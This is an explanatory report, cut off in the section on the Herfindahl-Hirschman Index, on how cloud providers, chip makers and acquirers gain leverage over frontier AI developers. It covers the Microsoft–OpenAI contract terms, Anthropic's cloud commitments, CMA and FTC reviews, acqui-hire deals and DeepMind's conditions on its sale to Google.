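A spending commitment obliges the developer to buy a minimum amount of computing from the provider. It brings the provider revenue and can also speed up the developer's work, because a provider will build data centres earlier if it knows somebody will pay for them.

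Exclusivity means the developer may use only one provider's cloud, or sell its models only there. The developer can then grow no faster than the provider adds computing capacity. An exclusive deal can also affect who builds frontier AI, since a newcomer can't rent chips that a provider has set aside for its partner. Parity is a weaker promise that the provider will get whatever the developer offers elsewhere, at the same time and on equally good terms. It can affect when the developer releases a model.

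A technology licence lets the provider use the developer's models, and sometimes the methods behind them. A provider that learned enough this way could build a frontier model itself.

A board seat comes with a vote on the developer's plans, so it could give the provider a say in how fast the developer moves and what safeguards it adds. An observer attends board meetings but cannot vote. A consultation right is weaker still, because the developer must ask for the provider's opinion but can ignore it.

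Providers often get much of their investment back as cloud revenue. FTC staff called this circular spending and thought it might limit what a provider stands to lose. Suppose a provider invests $4 billion in a developer that spends it all on the provider's cloud, and supplying the computing costs $2 billion. The provider gets shares priced at $4 billion for a net $2 billion, as long as it had no other customer for the servers. If others would have paid $4 billion for the same computing, the provider has given up that income, and the shares cost it $4 billion. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, so it was probably not getting its stake in OpenAI at half price.

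### The British scale of control

Competition authorities can review a takeover only if control has changed hands, so they need a way to measure a partner's power. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority uses a three-level scale. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), it applied this scale to the oldest of these partnerships.

Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. Policy here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without outright voting control, which is called a controlling interest. Material influence and de facto control each cover a range, with no clear boundary between them.

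The scale measures what a partner is able to do, so a partner can have material influence in the CMA's sense without ever having changed a decision. The term is therefore closer in meaning to leverage than to influence that has changed an outcome.

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after Microsoft had supported Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive. The CMA examined whether Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had become de facto control, looking at its power through money, compute and the technology licence. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy.

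Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with more than $13 billion, but had few formal rights. Its vetoes were mostly those of an ordinary financial investor. The agreements of 2019 and 2021 let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never did. It had a board observer for about half a year, until July 2024. The CMA nevertheless found instances of Microsoft using its position as the main funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. That position had weakened by October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group that included other large investors and arranged to borrow up to $4.4 billion from banks.

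Microsoft had more direct power over OpenAI through compute, because for years OpenAI could not go to another supplier. The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct as supplier had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

The licence restricted what OpenAI could do commercially. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, although the company later built its own product on OpenAI's models. However, Microsoft could not or did not stop everything. It seems to have been content with OpenAI's deal with Apple, and in August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, aimed at Microsoft's existing business customers.

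Microsoft's and OpenAI's accounts of their relationship need some caution. Microsoft acknowledged having had material influence since 2019, but this had little consequence for it, because the CMA could no longer review influence acquired so long ago. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024, while the two were renegotiating, OpenAI described Microsoft's power over "five critical inputs". The CMA redacted the inputs and what Microsoft could do with them.

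The CMA's decision was about its own jurisdiction, and it said explicitly that it was not ruling on whether the partnership harmed competition. In January 2025, while the CMA was still studying the case, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity, which the CMA cited as a reason for its conclusion.

### What the FTC's staff found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their agreements and answer questions about them, as part of a study of three partnerships. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It asked about the partners' role in launching products, setting prices and hiring staff.

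According to press reports and company announcements collected by FTC staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2024. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google had invested $2.55 billion. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. Public sources described the size of OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft only as "billions".

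At least one partnership let the provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Staff noted that some providers had used these rights more than others.

The parity terms went further. Under them, at least one developer effectively could not release a model on its own service before it appeared on its partner's cloud, or reserve a substantially better model for its direct customers. Such terms can delay a release until the partner is ready, but a partner would need stronger terms to block it altogether.

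The providers also learned how their partners worked. Some got access to model specifications and development methods, and at least one could see weekly revenue trends. One company described engineers working inside the partner's teams as "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how. At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, a permitted form of distillation. One provider called its partnership a bridge until its own model was competitive.

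The licence and the visits from engineers have not been enough to build a leading model. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo after three years as Anthropic's partner, and it was well behind the best closed models. The FTC did not reveal which partnership had which terms, so Amazon may have had less access than Microsoft. But Microsoft does not make one of the strongest models on sale either, even with its exclusive licence.

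The study also includes evidence on who can get the chips needed to build AI. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. The providers may not have meant to exclude anyone, but the effect was the same for a start-up that had to wait months for chips.

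Changing cloud providers is also slow. OpenAI's published code suggests that the company was still moving to Azure in December 2020, about 17 months after the partnership began.

The staff had to protect confidential information, so the published report has many redactions and phrases like "at least one", and readers usually cannot tell whether a partnership term applied to OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies' documents run only to September 2024, and the staff did not attempt a legal or economic analysis of the market.

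Two of the FTC's five commissioners, both Republicans, voted to publish the report but objected to its last main section, on how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions, and that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He did not object to the report's description of the contracts, which he thought added valuable insights.

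His colleague Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, suggested studying whether contracts between cloud providers and developers contain design requirements that restrict free speech. She was worried about political censorship, but a contract that can require a model to avoid certain opinions could also require it to refuse dangerous requests. The staff had not looked into either kind of requirement.

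### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. The deal made Azure the only cloud OpenAI used and gave Microsoft the sole right to sell the technology that came out of the partnership. OpenAI later won the right to sell products itself. The terms then changed in Microsoft's favour, and after 2023 they changed mostly in OpenAI's favour.

| | January 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
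|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Azure for everything | Any supplier for new compute; Azure keeps exclusive rights to sell access to the models to programmers | Any cloud, but products normally come to Azure first |
| Licence | Exclusive, except for AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products last to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Deciding when AGI has arrived | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | No longer affects payments |
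| Revenue share | Both ways | Until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's stake | Capped share of profits | About 27% | Not part of the new terms |

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licence excluded AGI from the start, so that Microsoft could profit from OpenAI's products on the way to AGI while the nonprofit kept AGI itself for the benefit of humanity.

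This mattered in negotiations because OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, so it could threaten to end Microsoft's rights (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The threat may have been weak, however. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could earn about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors could receive. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion, so if the report is right, it was unlikely to meet that condition for years.

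The partnership also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI without OpenAI until October 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team within two weeks of the ban's end. The timing suggests that the contract had kept one of the world's richest companies from competing at the frontier, at least openly. OpenAI had gained influence over who builds frontier AI by putting a condition on its investor.

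Microsoft made concessions to OpenAI in stages. In January 2025 it exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer it each new order before going elsewhere. OpenAI then began the Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi.

By then OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. In 2024 it had told the CMA that Microsoft held a right over the restructuring and had an incentive to use it to gain more influence. OpenAI (2025) set out the resulting agreement in October 2025. Microsoft backed the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal. In return, its rights to models and products would last until 2032 and now included models made after AGI, with "appropriate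 safety guardrails". OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, already well above the $92 billion at which the old structure had reportedly capped its profits. A panel of independent experts would now check any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer cut Microsoft off on its own.

Four months later Amazon planned a $50 billion investment in OpenAI as part of a wider deal. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI would buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and that Amazon would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for teams of AI agents. Microsoft complained about the deal but did not sue. OpenAI had also been renting computing capacity from Google since the previous summer.

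On 27 April 2026 Microsoft announced that its OpenAI licence would become non-exclusive and that OpenAI could serve all its products from any cloud. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, which would mean the expert panel's role had lasted six months.

The changes greatly improved OpenAI's alternative to a deal with Microsoft. Suppose OpenAI would earn 100 using Microsoft's cloud, before paying for it, and Microsoft could rent the same servers to others for 25. While the contract barred other suppliers, OpenAI might have earned only 10 without a deal. The gain from a deal was then 100 − 10 − 25 = 65, and an equal split paid Microsoft 25 + 32.5 = 57.5. If OpenAI can earn 70 from other clouds, after paying for them, the gain falls to 5 and Microsoft gets 27.5. If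 Microsoft charged only 25 and also asked OpenAI to change its conduct, OpenAI would have accepted a change that cost it up to 65 before the contract was revised, and up to 5 afterwards.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the $250 billion of purchases OpenAI has committed to make from Microsoft, so it can't simply leave. But Microsoft can no longer threaten to block OpenAI's growth by refusing to build more servers, because OpenAI can order them from another company.

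Microsoft's fallback also improved. In 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that if OpenAI vanished, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". It could now also pursue AGI by itself, and it had a cloud contract with Anthropic. It kept its stake in OpenAI, a long licence, a revenue share and, in ordinary cases, the first release on Azure. After seven years of partnership, Microsoft had gained a great deal of money but lost some control, mainly the power to decide where OpenAI could get compute and sell its models.

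### Anthropic's three clouds

Anthropic has never relied on a single provider. When it filed to go public, its minimum commitments were $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. It also expected to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more Google-designed chips, from Google and other suppliers.

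Amazon had invested between $13 billion and $18 billion by then, depending on how one counts. Its 14.6% stake carries no votes, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Amazon also has no board seat or observer. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* calculated that the stake would reach 23.8% if Amazon converted all its notes, but Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. The larger stake would also have carried no votes. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* explains that the shares can become ordinary voting shares when Amazon sells them, so only a buyer could vote with them.

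Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic shares in the first quarter of 2026.

Compute is Amazon's stronger source of leverage. Anthropic could not replace gigawatts of data centres within a few months, even with Google and Microsoft willing to help. But Amazon has promised to supply them and can't easily threaten to withhold them. Mint's *Explained* describes a contract that ends early only if Amazon commits a material breach. A dispute would also hurt Amazon financially. Its Anthropic shares were worth about $219 billion at November's price, so a dispute that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Amazon about $22 billion on paper, plus the lost cloud business.

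The contract also binds Anthropic, which has to pay the $110 billion, or about $11 billion a year, whether or not it uses the computing. If Anthropic moved its work to Google, it would pay Google for the new servers and Amazon for the ones it no longer used. Amazon can therefore be fairly sure of keeping Anthropic as a customer, but most of what it could still refuse Anthropic is in the future, such as extra capacity or priority when chips run short.

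Some of the partners' money comes with conditions. Amazon is releasing up to $15 billion of financing in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. An investor can easily check whether Anthropic has met either kind of target, so both meet the fifth condition for leverage. But they reward Anthropic for growing, and a developer that is short of a revenue target has a reason to release a model sooner. An investor who cared about safeguards could instead release money only after outside testers had examined a model.

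The cloud providers also have power over Anthropic because it makes so many of its sales through their marketplaces. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimated that the providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales in 2025. The providers also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms while selling models of their own. Anthropic warned investors that the relationships could lead to conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute, and that the providers could favour their own models. A prospectus lists possible risks, so the warning isn't evidence that any provider has done this. A provider that pushed customers away from Claude would lose its fee on those sales, and some of the customers would buy Claude from another cloud.

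Anthropic also has bargaining power. FTC staff found that at least one provider valued its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. Amazon and Google want Anthropic to use the chips they design and to suggest improvements to them. If Amazon offered worse terms, Google would gain a customer that Amazon has built data centres for.

### Chip makers that finance their customers

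Chip makers have started to invest in the developers that buy their chips. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Nvidia invested $30 billion in February 2026. In October 2025 AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI gets the shares as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises.

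Both chip makers were in effect offering a discount. Nvidia gives its customer cash towards chips in exchange for shares in the customer, while AMD charges full price and gives its customer AMD shares. Either arrangement lets the chip maker avoid cutting list prices for everybody else.

The private sale of Anthropic shares in November 2026 involved smaller stakes. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of the $26 billion total, and five other buyers took the remaining $6 billion. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $10 billion buys less than 1% of Anthropic, which is too small a vote to sway a decision.

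Rijo reports that $42 billion of notes from Broadcom will pay Anthropic's rent for chips, with 9% interest added to the debt rather than paid in cash. At that rate, the debt doubles in about eight years. Broadcom gets a customer for the chips it helps design, and Anthropic gets the chips years before it could pay for them out of profits. If Anthropic struggled to repay, Broadcom would have far more influence over it than a shareholder without votes.

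For now, this financing mainly affects who can build frontier AI and how fast. OpenAI and Anthropic can order chips that a newcomer with an equally good idea couldn't pay for. The financing may also affect which chips developers use, since a developer that has taken AMD's shares loses some of them if it stops installing AMD's chips. A chip maker could in principle make safety testing a condition of its investment, but it would have to turn away a buyer to enforce that condition.

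### Whether partners have changed the models

According to the CMA, OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue. OpenAI said it alone divides its resources between research, safety work and products. It had an interest in saying so, but the CMA also saw internal documents and found that OpenAI developed its models independently.

The published evidence of Microsoft's influence mostly concerns business matters, such as where OpenAI could sell its models and which companies it could work with. The redacted passages may contain other cases. For example, the CMA redacted what OpenAI "decided not to pursue" in the second half of 2024.

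Contracts have also affected releases. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which implies that its deal with Microsoft had restricted them. In the CMA's account of the 2023 agreement, one sentence begins "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models" and is then redacted. OpenAI had already published the weights of two models in August 2025, so either the older contract allowed some open-weight releases or Microsoft agreed to these. Amazon had a role in the June 2026 government order that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

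A partner can also change the safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure with its own content filtering, so the same question may get a different answer on Azure than from OpenAI directly.

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that they had. The tests did not require OpenAI to change how it trained GPT-4, but they let some people in India use the model before the agreed review. Microsoft could do this because it already had the model, and it would not have needed a vote on OpenAI's own board.

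## Acquisitions and hiring deals

Microsoft had to bargain with OpenAI over every change it wanted. An owner can make such changes alone, so a company that wants a say over frontier AI might do better to buy a developer outright. But much of an AI company's value lies in what its employees know, and they can resign.

### What a buyer gets

A company that buys an AI developer gets its weights, code, training data, customer contracts and, at first, its staff. The weights and code soon lose their value if the staff leave. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explained why in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision about the American start-up that made the chatbot Pi. The CMA considered the team to be the core of the business because products in this field quickly go out of date unless a capable team keeps developing them.

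An acquisition, or reports of one, can drive away a company's customers and suppliers. Scale AI prepared training data for several competing developers until Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Google and OpenAI then reportedly reduced their work with Scale because Meta, a competitor, now owned part of a company that saw their data. The same month, after press reports that OpenAI would buy the coding-tool maker Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude.

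Buyers try to keep staff by promising them shares that they receive only if they stay, usually for several years. California, which does not enforce most non-competes, makes an exception for people who sell their own stake in a business. A buyer there can therefore stop a founder from setting up a competitor for a while, but not an engineer who only worked for the company.

### Three ways to buy

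In a full purchase, the buyer gets all the shares and everything the company owns. In the United States, the companies must notify the Justice Department and the FTC in advance if the deal meets a size threshold, which Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) puts at $133.9 million for 2026. The agencies can then go to court to block the deal before it closes.

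A buyer can instead take a minority stake and hire the company's leader, as Meta did with Scale AI. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, the US merger notification law, covers purchases of voting shares and assets, but Meta's shares in Scale reportedly carried no votes.

In a hiring deal, the buyer hires the start-up's founders and best engineers and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology, without buying any shares. Taking a job is not a sale of assets, and companies have not treated a non-exclusive licence as one either, because the start-up can still use its technology and license it to others. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* explains that the test under antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and on paper it has not.

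A licence fee can pay off a company's investors, as a sale would. According to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors. Microsoft got the team without waiting for regulators.

### Whether the buyers' models improved

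Microsoft announced its deal with Inflection in March 2024 and hired nearly all of its staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind. Microsoft also raised Inflection's credit line and temporarily lent back some of the engineers it had hired. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses, and five months after the deal it announced limits on free use of Pi.

Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in September 2026, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Microsoft's own models still trail those of the three leading developers, but this is a poor test of what the team could do, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing AGI alone for the team's first 19 months there.

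Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, a start-up valued at more than $1 billion that was building AI agents to operate other software. American Action Forum reports that the founders and about 66% of the employees moved to Amazon. Two and a half years later, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was still about six months behind the best closed models. Amazon might have been further behind without the Adept team, but it had less need to catch up because it was already selling Claude and owned part of Anthropic.

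Google's deal with Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, looks better. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence and rehired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper who had left to co-found the company. Shazeer became one of the leaders of the Gemini models, which are now among the strongest on sale. But Google also had its own chips, a large research staff and, from 2023, a single lab that combined DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to Shazeer.

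Quartz (2026) reported in June that Shazeer was leaving for OpenAI, less than two years after he returned to Google. Google kept its licence to Character.AI's technology, but Shazeer took his knowledge of Gemini to OpenAI, subject to any confidentiality obligations he has. He was one of two prominent researchers Google DeepMind lost that week, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

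Google's next big hiring deal followed OpenAI's failed attempt to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, for about $3 billion. That purchase reportedly collapsed partly because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would have covered Windsurf's too. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion for a licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers. Cognition, which also makes coding tools, bought the rest of the company within days. Thirteen months later, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that Google's models were roughly six months behind the frontier on coding. The Windsurf hires hadn't closed that gap, though they might have kept it from growing.

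Meta paid more for Scale AI, which made training data and had no frontier model. In a letter to the antitrust agencies, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal put the price at more than $14 billion and noted that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to Meta to lead a new superintelligence lab. Eighteen months later, Meta was not among the makers of the three strongest model families. Meta had also hired researchers from rivals on very large pay packages and spent heavily on chips, so even a clear success would have been hard to attribute to the Scale deal.

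The largest purchases were conventional acquisitions. In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI in a share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, so the deal changed the funding of xAI's models more than control over their development. In April SpaceX announced an option to buy Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and it later agreed to buy the company for $60 billion in SpaceX shares.

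That deal closed on 14 August, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026), which reports that Cursor expected to use SpaceX's computing power to develop better models. SpaceX also got a product that many programmers already used. Four months is too short to judge the effect on xAI's models, which were still behind the leaders in December.

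In December 2025, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from Groq, which designs processors for inference, and hired several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. The Next Web calls Groq one of the most credible independent challengers in inference chips. Reports put the price of the deal at $17 billion or $20 billion, well over twice any value that investors had placed on the whole company. Groq still exists and has been raising $650 million to rebuild after losing its founder and senior engineers. The most likely effect on frontier AI is that developers will have one less strong alternative to Nvidia when they buy chips.

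Nvidia used the same structure with Poolside, a developer of coding models. It paid $6 billion for a licence and hired 109 people, which is about $55 million a person if the licence was worth nothing on its own.

None of these deals clearly took a company from behind to the frontier. Google was already close when it rehired Shazeer, and Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX remain behind despite their purchases. The deals may still have helped a lot, since there is no way to know where each company would be without them.

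### How regulators responded

The CMA was the first authority to work out in detail when hiring a team amounts to a merger. British law lets it review a deal only if two "enterprises" have come under common control, and defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. A company that only buys equipment and recruits staff on the open market has not acquired an enterprise. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting people and buying assets separately, and whether this was because those people and assets had already been working together.

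Microsoft argued that it had not acquired an enterprise, because each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, and the deal did not depend on how many accepted. Inflection kept Pi and all its intellectual property. Microsoft said the licence was only meant to let the new staff use what they knew without prompting a lawsuit.

The CMA replied that Microsoft had got a team with established projects, shared know-how and ways of working, and that the team had continued developing consumer AI there. It concluded that the staff and their know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence. A deal structured as recruitment can therefore still be reviewed in Britain.

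The CMA still cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection in September 2024. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business when it calculated market shares, which put Microsoft above the 25% threshold for the CMA's jurisdiction, but Inflection had added at most five percentage points. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users, and rivals did not see it as much of a threat. The same reasoning could lead to a different result for a start-up that its competitors feared.

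The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger but never decided the case. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that the Commission could not review deals referred by countries that lacked the power to review those deals themselves, and the countries that had referred this one withdrew their requests. The Commission has since encouraged member states to refer hiring deals that are too small for automatic EU review, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). This works only where national law lets the country review the deal.

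American authorities have moved more slowly, although most of the buyers are American. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, said the agency was beginning to examine hiring deals to make sure they were "not an attempt to get around" merger review, as Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported. The FTC can challenge a deal even if the companies didn't have to report it, and a company that structures a deal in order to avoid reporting breaks the HSR rules.

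In March the FTC's top antitrust official said the hiring deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting, according to Koenig (2026). By June the agency was asking the public whether its reporting rules covered such deals well enough. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that billion-dollar hiring deals made him "a little nervous".

The Justice Department has gone furthest, opening an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it and sending Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia defends the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs. The Next Web expects that proving Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review will be difficult, but thinks the use of a similar structure with Poolside could count against Nvidia. Investigators could seek fines, but The Next Web thinks they are unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal.

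No authority is known to have blocked or reversed any of these deals by December 2026, although Warren and her colleagues asked the agencies to do so where a deal breaks antitrust law. A ruling after a deal closes would have limited effect, because a court could cancel Nvidia's licence but could not order engineers back to Groq. Torys (2026) describes the start-ups left behind as often too hollowed out to compete. Reviewing deals before they close would make more difference, because the team would still be in place.

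### What DeepMind asked of Google

A start-up's owners may care how a buyer will use their technology, and they have the most bargaining power just before they sign. Google's purchase of DeepMind for $650 million in January 2014 shows how much they can get at that point. The purchase also helped Google more than any of the later deals helped their buyers, since the London lab now makes Gemini.

DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 because it was short of money. In Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls that he needed about $7 billion to keep up with the technology giants and could barely raise $10 million. Larger companies were offering up to $10 million to researchers who earned $100,000. Hassabis therefore had a poor alternative to selling, but Google badly wanted him and his team.

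As conditions for selling DeepMind to Google, Hassabis and Suleyman asked for a ban on military use of its technology and an ethics and safety board that included outsiders. The board was meant to dilute Google's control of the technology. Hassabis also wanted to run the lab himself, keep its way of recruiting and stay in London. These conditions appear in *不得用於軍事用途、控制權被削弱…Google吞下顧慮收購DeepMind都因他*, a Chinese-language excerpt from a book by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby.

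Don Harrison, who handled the deal for Google, told Mallaby that he doubted whether a company could sign a contract that kept it from pursuing its shareholders' interests, and worried that the shareholders might sue. He said Google accepted the terms only because it believed Hassabis was the future of its AI strategy. In as many as half of its deals, Google could accept the founder leaving.

The ethics board never became a visible check on Google. In January 2016 Hassabis said it had met and its discussions were confidential. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on the board but never found out.

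DeepMind's founders then sought stronger legal protection for their independence. Mint, drawing on Mallaby's book, describes about three years of negotiations, code-named Project Mario, over Hassabis and Suleyman's proposal for a partly independent company overseen by a board of nine. Reid Hoffman, who later co-founded Inflection with Suleyman, offered $1 billion to back a walkout. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused to let AI leave the core of the company, and Hassabis eventually stopped pushing.

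In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks on DeepMind's autonomy from Google were over. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind told The Verge that it still had operational autonomy. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Gemini became a Google product.

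The ban on military use did not last either. Google publicly promised in 2018 not to build AI weapons, after thousands of employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post explaining why, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". The contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. More than 600 employees had signed a letter against such a deal, and Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that they learned from the press that Google had signed it. The DeepMind researcher Alex Turner,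 who had tried to stop the deal from inside the company, later resigned. He describes the episode in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* as a failure to keep ethical promises under pressure.

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google abolished the separate post of DeepMind chief executive, and the lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that nobody had pushed him out and that he preferred science to running a technology company.

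### Whether a promise made at a sale binds the buyer

Google has never published the terms of its 2014 purchase of DeepMind, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke a contract, whether the founders agreed to a change, or whether the ban on military use had an end date. Even a clear contract would have been hard to enforce. Google could replace DeepMind's directors after the sale, so DeepMind was unlikely to sue. The former shareholders might have had a claim, but they had already received their money and would have struggled to show a financial loss from military use.

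The promise of an ethics board also left many details unspecified. If a contract doesn't state who appoints the members or whether they can block a project, the owner decides, as Grossman and Hart's account of ownership predicts. Google ended up with a review board made up of its own executives.

After the sale, DeepMind's founders still had leverage because they could leave. Suppose the buyer would lose 20 by keeping a promise, and the founders would leave if it broke the promise. If the buyer would lose 100 when they left, it keeps its word. Once it has thousands of other researchers who know the same methods, it might lose only 10 when the founders leave, so it is 10 better off breaking the promise. Hoffman's $1 billion would have made it easier for the founders to leave, but they would have had to leave behind their code and Google's computers.

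Google did keep its promise to let DeepMind stay in London, where Hassabis still works. That promise required little of Google, and anyone could check whether Google was keeping it.

A seller who wants stricter conditions to last has to keep something the buyer will need later, or give it to someone the buyer can't replace. DeepMind's founders could have kept ownership of the technology and licensed it to Google, with the licence ending if Google used it for weapons. They could also have given independent trustees a special share with a veto, much as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over Anthropic's board. Project Mario aimed at something similar, but by then Google already owned DeepMind and didn't need to agree.

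## How concentrated the inputs and markets are

How hard it is to replace a supplier depends partly on the number and size of the others. Competition authorities combine the two in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers. Albert Hirschman introduced the idea of adding up squared shares in his 1945 book on trade and dependence.

### The index

To calculate the HHI, square each supplier's market share in percent and add up the results:

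HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. Three suppliers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give an index of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000.

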